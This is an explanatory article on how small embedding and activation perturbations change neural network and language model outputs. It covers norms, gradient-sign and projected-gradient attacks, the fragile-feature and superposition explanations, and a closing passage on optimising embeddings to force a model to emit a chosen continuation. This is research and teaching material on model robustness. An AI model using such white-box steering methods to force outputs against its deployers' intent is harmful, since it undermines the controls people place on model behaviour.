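# Embedding perturbations and adversarial inputs: how small changes alter a language model's output

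## What is an embedding, and what counts as a small change to one?

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. It computes with numbers, so it first looks up a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, for each piece of its input text. This vector is called an embedding. A perturbation is a change to the model's input or to any vector the model computes from that input.

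Among perturbations of equal size, most barely alter the output, but a few change it completely. Researchers documented this in deep networks for image recognition, where a change too faint to see could turn a correct label into a wrong one. They called an input an "adversarial example" if someone had changed it slightly to make a model get it wrong. In language models, this sensitivity also matters when nobody intends harm, because typing errors, unusual words and rounding in the computer's arithmetic all perturb the model.

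### From text to the next token

In an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the company's text-splitting software turns the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six whole numbers: 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. Each number stands for a token, a piece of text that the model handles as one unit. The words "is" and "great" and the exclamation mark take one token each, and the unusual word "tiktoken" takes three ("t", "ikt" and "oken"). The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. OpenAI builds its vocabularies by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several. A few entries, known as glitch tokens, are so rare in training text that a model cannot reliably repeat them.

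The model next looks up each token's embedding in a table. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these two downloadable models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which extends the list that produced the six numbers above. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, stores an embedding of 2,880 numbers for each token, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), so the whole table holds about 579 million numbers. For the example sentence, the model copies six rows of the table, or 17,280 numbers. According to *VASAE* (2026), GPT-2-small has 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and embeddings of 4,096.

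Each of the six positions in the sentence now has a running vector, which starts out as the embedding. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 24 of them in gpt-oss-20b. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two parts of a layer. The attention part works out how much weight a position should give to itself and to each earlier position, and brings in information from them in that proportion. The feed-forward part treats each position on its own: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. In both parts the model adds the result to the running vector and does not replace it:

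new vector = old vector + attention result + feed-forward result

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. A perturbation of the embedding therefore stays in the sum unless some layer cancels it. Every later layer computes on the altered vector, and attention can carry the effect to later positions. Modern models also rescale the vector to a standard size before each part of a layer, so the size of a perturbation matters relative to the size of the vector it alters.

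Elhage and colleagues note that many researchers also call the running vectors "embeddings". It is clearer to use "embedding" only for the vector in the lookup table and "activation" for any vector the model computes while processing an input. A "sentence embedding" is a single vector that represents a whole text.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This gives each token's logit, its score as the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit. Other settings draw a token at random according to the probabilities. The model then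 appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so one different token can change all the text that follows, as Du, Khan and colleagues found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026).

### The gaps between tokens

Text is discrete, so a writer can replace "great" with "good", but no token lies a tenth of the way from one to the other. An embedding can change gradually because each of its 2,880 numbers can change by any amount. The embeddings of a vocabulary are a finite set of points in this continuous space, so almost every point in the space corresponds to no token.

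*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the gaps between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Distance here is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest pair of tokens lay 0.030 apart, and the median token lay 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. The perturbations under study changed each coordinate by at most 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7% of the narrowest gap, so they moved a vector slightly away from its token's embedding but never as far as another token's. The gaps will differ in larger models.

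*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports a check in the opposite direction. The researchers perturbed the embeddings of an input and then searched the vocabulary for the token closest to each altered vector. In every task they got the original tokens back, although the perturbations had changed the vectors substantially.

Someone who can only type cannot control an embedding this finely. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) states formally that infinitely small changes are undefined for tokens, and that the smallest possible step is to swap a token for its nearest neighbour.

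### Three senses of "small"

Nearly all of this research concerns "small" changes, and the word has three senses that are easy to confuse.

One is a small norm. The norm of a vector is its length, and there is more than one way to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual definitions. For a perturbation δ with coordinates δ₁ to δₙ:

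- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line length
- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|, the biggest change to any single coordinate

A limit of ε (epsilon) on a perturbation means the perturbation's norm can't exceed ε. The choice of norm matters a lot in spaces with thousands of dimensions. If all 2,880 coordinates of an embedding change by 0.01, the L-infinity norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is about 0.54. Changing just one coordinate by 0.54 gives the same L2 norm, but an L-infinity norm 54 times as large.

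The limit must also be scaled to the model, since embeddings are longer in some models than in others. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) set the limit at 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length (L2 norm) of a model's token embeddings. They applied it to each token separately, so every embedding in the prompt could change at once. With six tokens, the perturbation of the whole input could be up to √6 (about 2.4) times the per-token limit.

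A change can also be small in the sense that it alters few parts of the input, however much each one changes. The L0 distance that Carlini and Wagner use counts altered coordinates, while other studies count altered vectors or words. Replacing one token in a long document is a small change by this measure, even if the new embedding is far from the old one.

In the remaining sense, a change is small if it barely alters the text's meaning for a human reader. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that image researchers accept a norm as a reasonable stand-in for what a person would notice, but that text has no equally good substitute. Early work on text counted changed words. Later work often limited the angle between the sentence embeddings of the two texts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. *Brittlebench* (2026),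 a test of how models handle edited prompts, uses the more practical criterion that an edit preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the edit removes nothing needed to find it. Although the paper describes the edited queries as equivalent for a person but quite different for the model, the edits other than paraphrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.962 to the originals. That figure is the output of a neural network and is weaker evidence of unchanged meaning than a reader's judgement.

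A change to the example sentence can be small in one sense but not in another. Misspelling "great" as "graet" changes the tokens but leaves the meaning intact for a reader. Replacing "great" with "awful" changes only one word but reverses the meaning. Adding 0.001 to every coordinate of every embedding changes all 17,280 numbers, but the perturbation has a very small norm and does not correspond to any text.

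The appropriate sense of "small change" depends on what the person making the change needs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define "adversarial example" more broadly, as any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small. They give the example of someone who streams a boxing match illegally and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or add a large border, because viewers will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can watch the fight. A limit on the norm would describe this situation badly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that studies of image classifiers usually confined changes to a set distance from a given image, whereas studies of language models almost always allow any input. Success rates from the two settings are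 therefore not directly comparable.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a model's vectors had two coordinates and its vocabulary had two tokens, "yes" with the output vector (1, 0) and "no" with the output vector (0.9, 0.6). For some question the final vector is (1.0, 0.2). The logits are then:

- "yes": 1 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.00
- "no": 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.02

The answer is "no". If a perturbation moves the final vector to (1.0, 0.1), the logit of "yes" stays at 1.00, the logit of "no" falls to 0.96, and the answer changes to "yes". The perturbation has length 0.1, about a tenth of the vector's length.

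The logit margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. Before the change, it was 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of 50.5% for "no". After the change, that probability fell only slightly, to 49.0%, but the answer flipped because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

Other perturbations of the same final vector turn out differently:

| Final vector | Length of perturbation | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Answer | Margin |
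|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) | none | 1.00 | 1.02 | no | 0.02 |
| (1.0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | yes | 0.04 |
| (1.0, 0.3) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.08 | no | 0.08 |
| (1.6, 0.3) | 0.61 | 1.60 | 1.62 | no | 0.02 |
| (1.006, 0.165) | 0.036 | 1.006 | 1.004 | yes | 0.002 |

The longest perturbation in the table leaves the margin unchanged, while the shortest one flips the answer. This happens because the margin of "no" over "yes" is the dot product of the final vector with the difference between the two output vectors, (0.9, 0.6) − (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0.6). A perturbation at right angles to this difference leaves the margin unchanged, whatever its length. A perturbation pointing directly against it reduces the margin most for its length, and needs a length of only 0.02 ÷ √(0.1² + 0.6²), or about 0.033, to produce a tie.

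Du and colleagues state the condition for a vocabulary of any size. Another token overtakes the top token exactly when its logit gains on the top token's logit by more than the original gap between them. In the example, "yes" gains 0.06 on "no", which is more than the original gap of 0.02. A change that raises all logits equally does not affect the choice.

Whether a margin is small depends on the model. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) notes that multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the margins by that number without changing any choice. A margin is therefore informative only when compared with how far perturbations move that model's logits. Margins also vary widely from one step to the next. Du and colleagues compared two runs of TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, on 100 school mathematics problems. The median margin was about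 5.9 among the answers on which both runs agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases where the runs diverged, the margin at the point of divergence was exactly zero.

### Random changes, chosen changes and access to the model

The gradient of a quantity is the direction that raises it fastest. For the lead of "no" in the example, the gradient with respect to the final vector is (−0.1, 0.6), and a step against it lowers the lead fastest for a given L2 length. Under an L-infinity limit, the best step instead moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the lead. The gradient-sign method, which Carlini and Wagner describe, finds this step using only the sign of each gradient entry. With ε = 0.03, the final vector becomes (1.03, 0.17) and the logits become 1.030 for "yes" and 1.029 for "no", so "yes" wins.

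Software computes the gradient for a perturbation of the input embeddings by working backwards through all the layers. Because the layers are non-linear, the gradient gives an accurate estimate of the perturbation's effect only near the starting point. Search methods therefore take several short steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps.

A random perturbation is chosen without using the gradient. In the two-dimensional example, about 39% of all perturbations of length 0.1 flip the answer, and none of length 0.03 do. Tests with random noise measure a model's typical behavior, while gradient search looks for the worst case within a limit, so a model can do well on random noise and still fail under gradient search.

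Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries and see the results. In a gray-box attack, which falls between the two, the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-20b has its parameters and can also feed it altered vectors directly. A user who can only send text cannot do this, because the service converts the text to vectors itself, so every input vector is the exact embedding of some token.

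Text is difficult to work with even when the model's parameters are available. The gradient gives a direction in continuous space, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no token. Rando and colleagues give this as a reason gradient methods work less well on text than on images. Evidence that a tiny change to an embedding can redirect a model's output therefore doesn't establish whether any sentence could do the same.

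## Why can a small, well-chosen change have a large effect?

Most of the evidence about why small changes can have large effects comes from image classifiers and tiny artificial networks. Pixel values, like the numbers in an embedding, can change by any amount, so a search for an adversarial image can follow the gradient directly.

### The discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from images that a network labelled correctly. For each one they searched for the shortest perturbation that would produce a wrong label of their choice. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimized a sum of two terms:

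c × (size of the perturbation) + (loss for the wrong label)

The loss falls as the network gives more probability to the wrong label. A larger constant c puts more weight on keeping the perturbation small, and the researchers adjusted c until the search only just produced that label.

The search worked on every image the researchers tried. It made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label pictures of various things as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so the change was less than two steps, which a person could hardly see.

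Random changes caused far fewer errors than chosen ones, even when they were larger. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units got every image wrong after a chosen distortion averaging 0.065 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images.

The perturbations also caused errors in other networks. The researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then designed perturbations for one network and enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel. A network of a different shape trained on the same half misclassified 98% of the perturbed images, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3%. Networks trained on different images of the same kind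 therefore share at least part of the weakness.

To see how much a small perturbation could grow, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each layer of AlexNet could multiply its length. The factors ranged from 2.75 to 11 across eight layers, and their product, ignoring normalization, is about 790,000. This is an upper bound, which a perturbation could reach only by pointing in the worst direction at every layer. Although a small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, a large one does not prove that they exist.

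### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might lie in rare, tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that adversarial inputs fill broad regions and arise because the effects of small changes to many coordinates add up.

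A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose that each input may change by at most e. Someone who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight by e and lower every input that has a negative weight by e, so that every term pushes the sum up. The sum then rises by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. No other change within the limit raises the sum further.

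An embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. If the weights have size 0.05 and e = 0.01, the chosen change moves the sum by 4,096 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 2.05. With random signs, about half the terms are positive and half are negative, so they nearly cancel, and the sum typically moves by √4,096 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.03. Both changes have an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.64, yet the chosen one has 64 times the effect. If the sum were the lead of one token's logit over another's, the chosen change could overturn a lead of 2, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1, while a random change would barely alter it.

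The gap widens with the number of coordinates. With the same weights and the same e:

| Coordinates | Chosen signs | Random signs (typical) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 4 |
| 768 (one GPT-2-small embedding) | 0.38 | 0.014 | 28 |
| 4,096 (one Llama-3.1-8B embedding) | 2.05 | 0.032 | 64 |
| 24,576 (six such embeddings) | 12.3 | 0.078 | 157 |

Designers usually give wider layers smaller weights to keep the sums in a workable range, so the effect of the chosen change grows more slowly in real networks than in the table. The ratio does not depend on the overall size of the weights, but it falls somewhat when some weights are larger than others. For weights that follow a bell curve, it is about 51 at 4,096 coordinates.

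A whole network is more complicated than one sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks nonetheless respond in a nearly linear way, because designers choose components that are easy to train, and such components are close to linear. The gradient of the loss then plays the part of the weights. This is the reasoning behind the gradient-sign method, which takes one step:

perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

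A single gradient-sign step with ε = 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. This ε is the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image on the network's input scale. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a network got 89.4% of images wrong and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, though people can still read digits altered by that amount. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced errors on 87% of images. Training on images with random changes of ±ε barely helped, and a network trained this way still got 86.2% of the gradient-sign images wrong.

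Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the errors of different models. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial image, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. By the same measure, a strongly non-linear model, which responds only near particular points, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. Much of the deep network's behavior on these images therefore resembled a linear model's.

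Later work found that the linearity is far from exact. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is exactly linear inside each of many small regions of input space, but its slope changes at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its gradient-sign version lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The finding rules out strict linearity, but a weaker version of the explanation could still hold, in which the slope changes at each border but keeps roughly the same direction, so that the small effects still add up. Goodfellow and colleagues' own plots fit this version. Along the gradient-sign direction, the logits follow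 a few long, nearly straight segments, and the wrong label holds over a wide range of ε.

### Taking several steps

Where the slope does change direction, a single large step can go astray. Projected gradient descent is the repeated form of the method:

next input = nearest allowed point to [current input + α × sign(gradient at the current input)]

Here α is the step size in each coordinate. "Projected" refers to the return to the nearest allowed point. If a coordinate has moved more than ε from its original value, this return brings it back to the ε limit.

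A made-up example with two coordinates, a and b, shows the difference. Suppose that the correct answer leads the runner-up by

lead = 0.2 − a + 0.5b − 20ab

and that each coordinate starts at 0 and may change by at most 0.1. At the start, the lead falls if a rises and b falls. One full step in that direction reaches (0.1, −0.1), where the lead is 0.25, higher than before. Steps of 0.04 turn out differently:

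| Step | a | b | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.020 |

After the first step the gradient for b changes sign, so the search starts moving b in the opposite direction. At step 3 the coordinate a would reach 0.12, so the projection sets it back to 0.10. At step 4 the lead is negative and the answer has changed.

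In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how reliable this search is by starting it from 100,000 random points within the limit for each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points, with perturbations at nearly right angles to one another, but the final losses were almost the same, with no extreme cases. Other methods that use only gradients are therefore unlikely to find perturbations with much higher losses, though the experiment could not rule out a rare one that gradients do not lead to.

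The extra steps matter when a network resists the one-step method. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on perturbed images to make it more resistant. It correctly labelled 87.3% of ordinary images, 56.1% of images perturbed in one step, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. The one-step test would have overstated the network's resistance by about ten percentage points compared with the twenty-step test.

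### Fragile patterns in the data

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why the model learns weights that are sensitive to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason in the training data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, and some of these patterns may be too faint for a person to notice.

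Suppose, for instance, that photographs of cats contained a faint texture that shifted certain pixels by 0.01, and photographs of dogs contained its opposite. A classifier could use the texture to label nearly every photograph correctly, and a perturbation of 0.02 per pixel would turn one texture into the other. Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature. They use "feature" for any number f(x) that one can compute from an input x, and they define the terms for labels y of +1 and −1:

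- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is positive, so that the feature tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after the most harmful allowed perturbation of every input. Otherwise it is non-robust.

They tested the idea by training a classifier on images whose labels looked wrong. They perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. An image that a person would clearly see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. The experiment used both CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

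| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the more demanding test. If every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible shapes will label real dogs as cats. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and relying on the visible shapes should give even less. The classifier reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help identify real cats.

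Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to argue that perturbations carry over between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. They trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The more a design learned from this set, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled it.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite another researcher's adversarial examples that contain no fragile patterns and from which a new classifier learns nothing. They extracted the fragile patterns with supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in their own right.

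### Features that share directions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. From here on, a "feature" is again a property that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A network can use these directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too.

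Networks can tolerate this because most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so only a few are active at once. A ReLU unit with a suitable threshold can then cut off the small false signals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the extreme case of two features in a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half the variation in each.

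The protection depends on the input being sparse in the usual way. If the network reads feature j by taking the dot product of its activation with the feature's direction vⱼ, the result is

reading of feature j = aⱼ + (a₁ × overlap of v₁ with vⱼ) + (a₂ × overlap of v₂ with vⱼ) + …

where aⱼ is the true strength of feature j and the other terms come from the other features. On an ordinary input most of these terms are zero. An adversary can make many of them slightly different from zero at the same time, with signs that match the overlaps.

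Suppose a layer stores 100 features as directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions. The typical (root mean square) overlap between two features must then be at least 0.2. Suppose also that one feature is absent, with a true strength of 0, and that its overlap with each of the other 99 is either 0.2 or −0.2. An adversary raises the strength of each feature with a positive overlap by 0.05 and lowers the strength of each feature with a negative overlap by the same amount. The reading of the absent feature becomes 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, almost as if it were fully present. If the signs of the changes were random, the typical reading would be √99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.1, which a threshold can remove.

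The linear argument applies here too, with the overlaps as the weights. The 99 small changes together have an L2 norm of 0.5, while switching on the feature directly would take a change of norm 1, so interference only halves the size of the perturbation needed in this example. The reduction grows with the number of features per dimension. It may also grow with depth, because false activations in one layer feed into the next and can create more there.

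Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks that compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They limited perturbations to 10% of the average input length. As the networks began to use superposition, their vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. More training data would not remove the effect, because superposition is the best solution for these networks even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant, however, to say how far superposition accounts for adversarial examples in practice.

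### Stronger tests of superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested for an effect in both directions, using toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions.

To test how superposition affects vulnerability, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. Sparser data leads a network to store more features per dimension, and networks that did so were generally more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dropped around the point where networks stored their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to test the networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks less vulnerable on sparser data, contrary to the overall trend they found, because fewer units are active to pass on a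 perturbation.

To see how superposition changes with vulnerability, researchers trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks became more robust, and they stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity. In a comparison of one robust and one non-robust network, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the non-robust one.

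The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is indirect because nobody has a full list of its features. Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary version with versions that other researchers had made robust. They fitted each with sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to rebuild an activation from a few learned directions. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for the more robust versions, which is consistent with less superposition. In the network's last stage, an ordinary image activated 126 of the learned directions on average, while an image altered by projected gradient descent, a multi-step method, activated 351. The one-step method raised that count only to 128, although it increased the counts in early stages by almost 30%. The large rise in the last stage is therefore not common to all adversarial images.

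Gorton and Lewis could not adjust superposition in ResNet18, so they could not measure how much it contributes to adversarial examples in a real network. They conclude that it is at least one cause and may be the main one.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links this account to the fragile patterns of Ilyas and colleagues. He built data with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 features, 30 times weaker, to represent non-robust ones. Toy networks trained on adversarial inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, and with fewer features to store, they had less superposition. However, his settings nearly guaranteed this result, because the perturbations could have a length of about 1 while the weak features never exceeded 0.2, so a perturbation could easily overwhelm them. Elimadi describes the set-up as an approximation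 and leaves testing on real networks to future work.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied interference in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which first appeared in October 2025. They gave small linear networks a task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the class with the highest total is correct. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. They counted a perturbation as adversarial only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct answer.

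They derived the best perturbation for raising class k over class j within an L2 limit. It changes each input in proportion to the dot product of that input's direction with (wₖ − wⱼ), the difference between the two classes' output vectors. Even an input unrelated to either class should therefore change if its direction overlaps with that difference. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the one given by this formula, compared with 0 for random directions. This agreement alone is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the margin between the two classes, whatever the cause of the weights.

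The experiments that removed interference are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tested. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. In another experiment, the researchers kept one class at right angles to all the others, and perturbations that moved inputs between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

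The study also uses the arrangement of features to explain why some perturbations that fool one network also fool others. When input features were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred between networks. Strong correlations between the features made the networks arrange them in nearly the same way, which raised the transfer rate to 98%.

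Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention and feed-forward layers like those of a language model. They inserted a narrow layer before the output to force the classes to share dimensions. They used only the output vectors to predict how a perturbation, such as one that changes the classification from truck to car, would affect the logits of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Even without a narrow layer, a training penalty on large weights reduced the effective dimensions of the activations, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the penalty increased.

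These correlations cover only successful perturbations, so adversarial examples still existed in the ten-dimensional case, where interference between the classes explained little about them. The two-dimensional layer was also a severe constraint, cutting accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 59%. Stevinson and colleagues state that their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

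### Which results separate the explanations?

The explanations are partly compatible. Small effects could build up through addition over many coordinates, while the data and the arrangement of features determine which directions are sensitive. Among other proposals, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the inputs a network confidently assigns to any one class extend in nearly every dimension and so pass close to every image. Some results still fit one explanation much better than another.

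A model can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs without superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier with no hidden layer to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of the pixels. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered by the gradient-sign method with ε = 0.25. Superposition cannot be the cause, because this classifier has no hidden activations in which features could overlap. The linear argument fully explains the result, and for such a classifier the gradient-sign method gives the exact worst case for a given ε.

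Changing a network's number of dimensions while keeping the task the same distinguishes adversarial examples caused by superposition from those caused by fragile patterns in the data. In the task that Stevinson and colleagues designed, every input number is genuine evidence for its class, and the network has no faint pattern to pick up. Adversarial examples appeared only when the network had to compress its classes, which the data alone does not explain. The same property of the input can therefore be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction.

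A classifier trained on the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues learned a good deal about ordinary images. It should have learned nothing about them if the perturbations merely triggered accidental overlaps. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful in themselves and also interfere with the target. This would reconcile the two accounts, but they did not test this idea separately. The transfer of perturbations between networks is less decisive evidence, because similar weights, patterns or arrangements of features would each produce it.

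The strongest tests of the superposition account so far used toy networks and image classifiers. Language models meet the conditions for superposition, since their vocabularies contain many more tokens than their vectors have dimensions. But they also appear to correct some small errors internally, which toy networks with a single compressed layer cannot show. To test the account as directly on a language model as on a toy network, researchers would have to vary how many features the model stores per dimension without changing its training data. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this even for ResNet18.

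## How much of the output can a few altered vectors control?

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a perturbation can only change that label. A language model can continue a prompt in an enormous number of ways, and someone with its parameters can search for a perturbation that produces one exact continuation. The length of the longest continuation that the search can force measures how much control a perturbation gives.

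In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured this length in eight small models. The paper first appeared in 2023 as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, and the models date from that year or earlier. Five of them belong to Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open research models.

### How the search works

Fort started with a context of random tokens and let the model look up their embeddings as usual. He then added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first *a* tokens and searched for values that would make the model continue with a target text of *t* tokens. The target tokens were random too, so the model's knowledge of language gave it no help in guessing them. The search repeats three steps:

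1. The model reads the altered context followed by the target, and gives each target token a probability based on everything before it.
2. Software computes the loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the target tokens, and its gradient with respect to the perturbation.
3. An optimiser called Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, changes the perturbation so as to lower the loss.

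The search ends after 300 rounds, or earlier if the model's top predictions match the whole target. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Fort calls the altered vectors activations, but in all his detailed experiments they were the embeddings at the start of the model.

In one example, the context was "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding of "A" made the model continue with "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it output 40 tokens of a poem.

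Fort repeated the search for target lengths from 1 to over 1,000 tokens, with new random contexts and targets each time. He scored each run by the fraction of target tokens the model predicted correctly, fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, and read off t_max, the length at which the score falls to 50%. Elsewhere he defines success as reproducing the whole target, but at t_max about half the target tokens are still wrong. The longest text the model can reproduce without error is therefore shorter than t_max.

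A few wrong tokens can change most of a model's output. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, trained single input vectors to make Llama models reproduce passages from books. The models predicted 99% of tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens at every step, but under 1% of tokens matched when the models had to continue from their own output. The errors in the first case were almost all in the first two tokens, and when these were left uncorrected, the text that followed no longer matched the passage.

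### The scaling law

Fort found that t_max grows roughly in proportion to the number of altered embeddings:

t_max = κ × a

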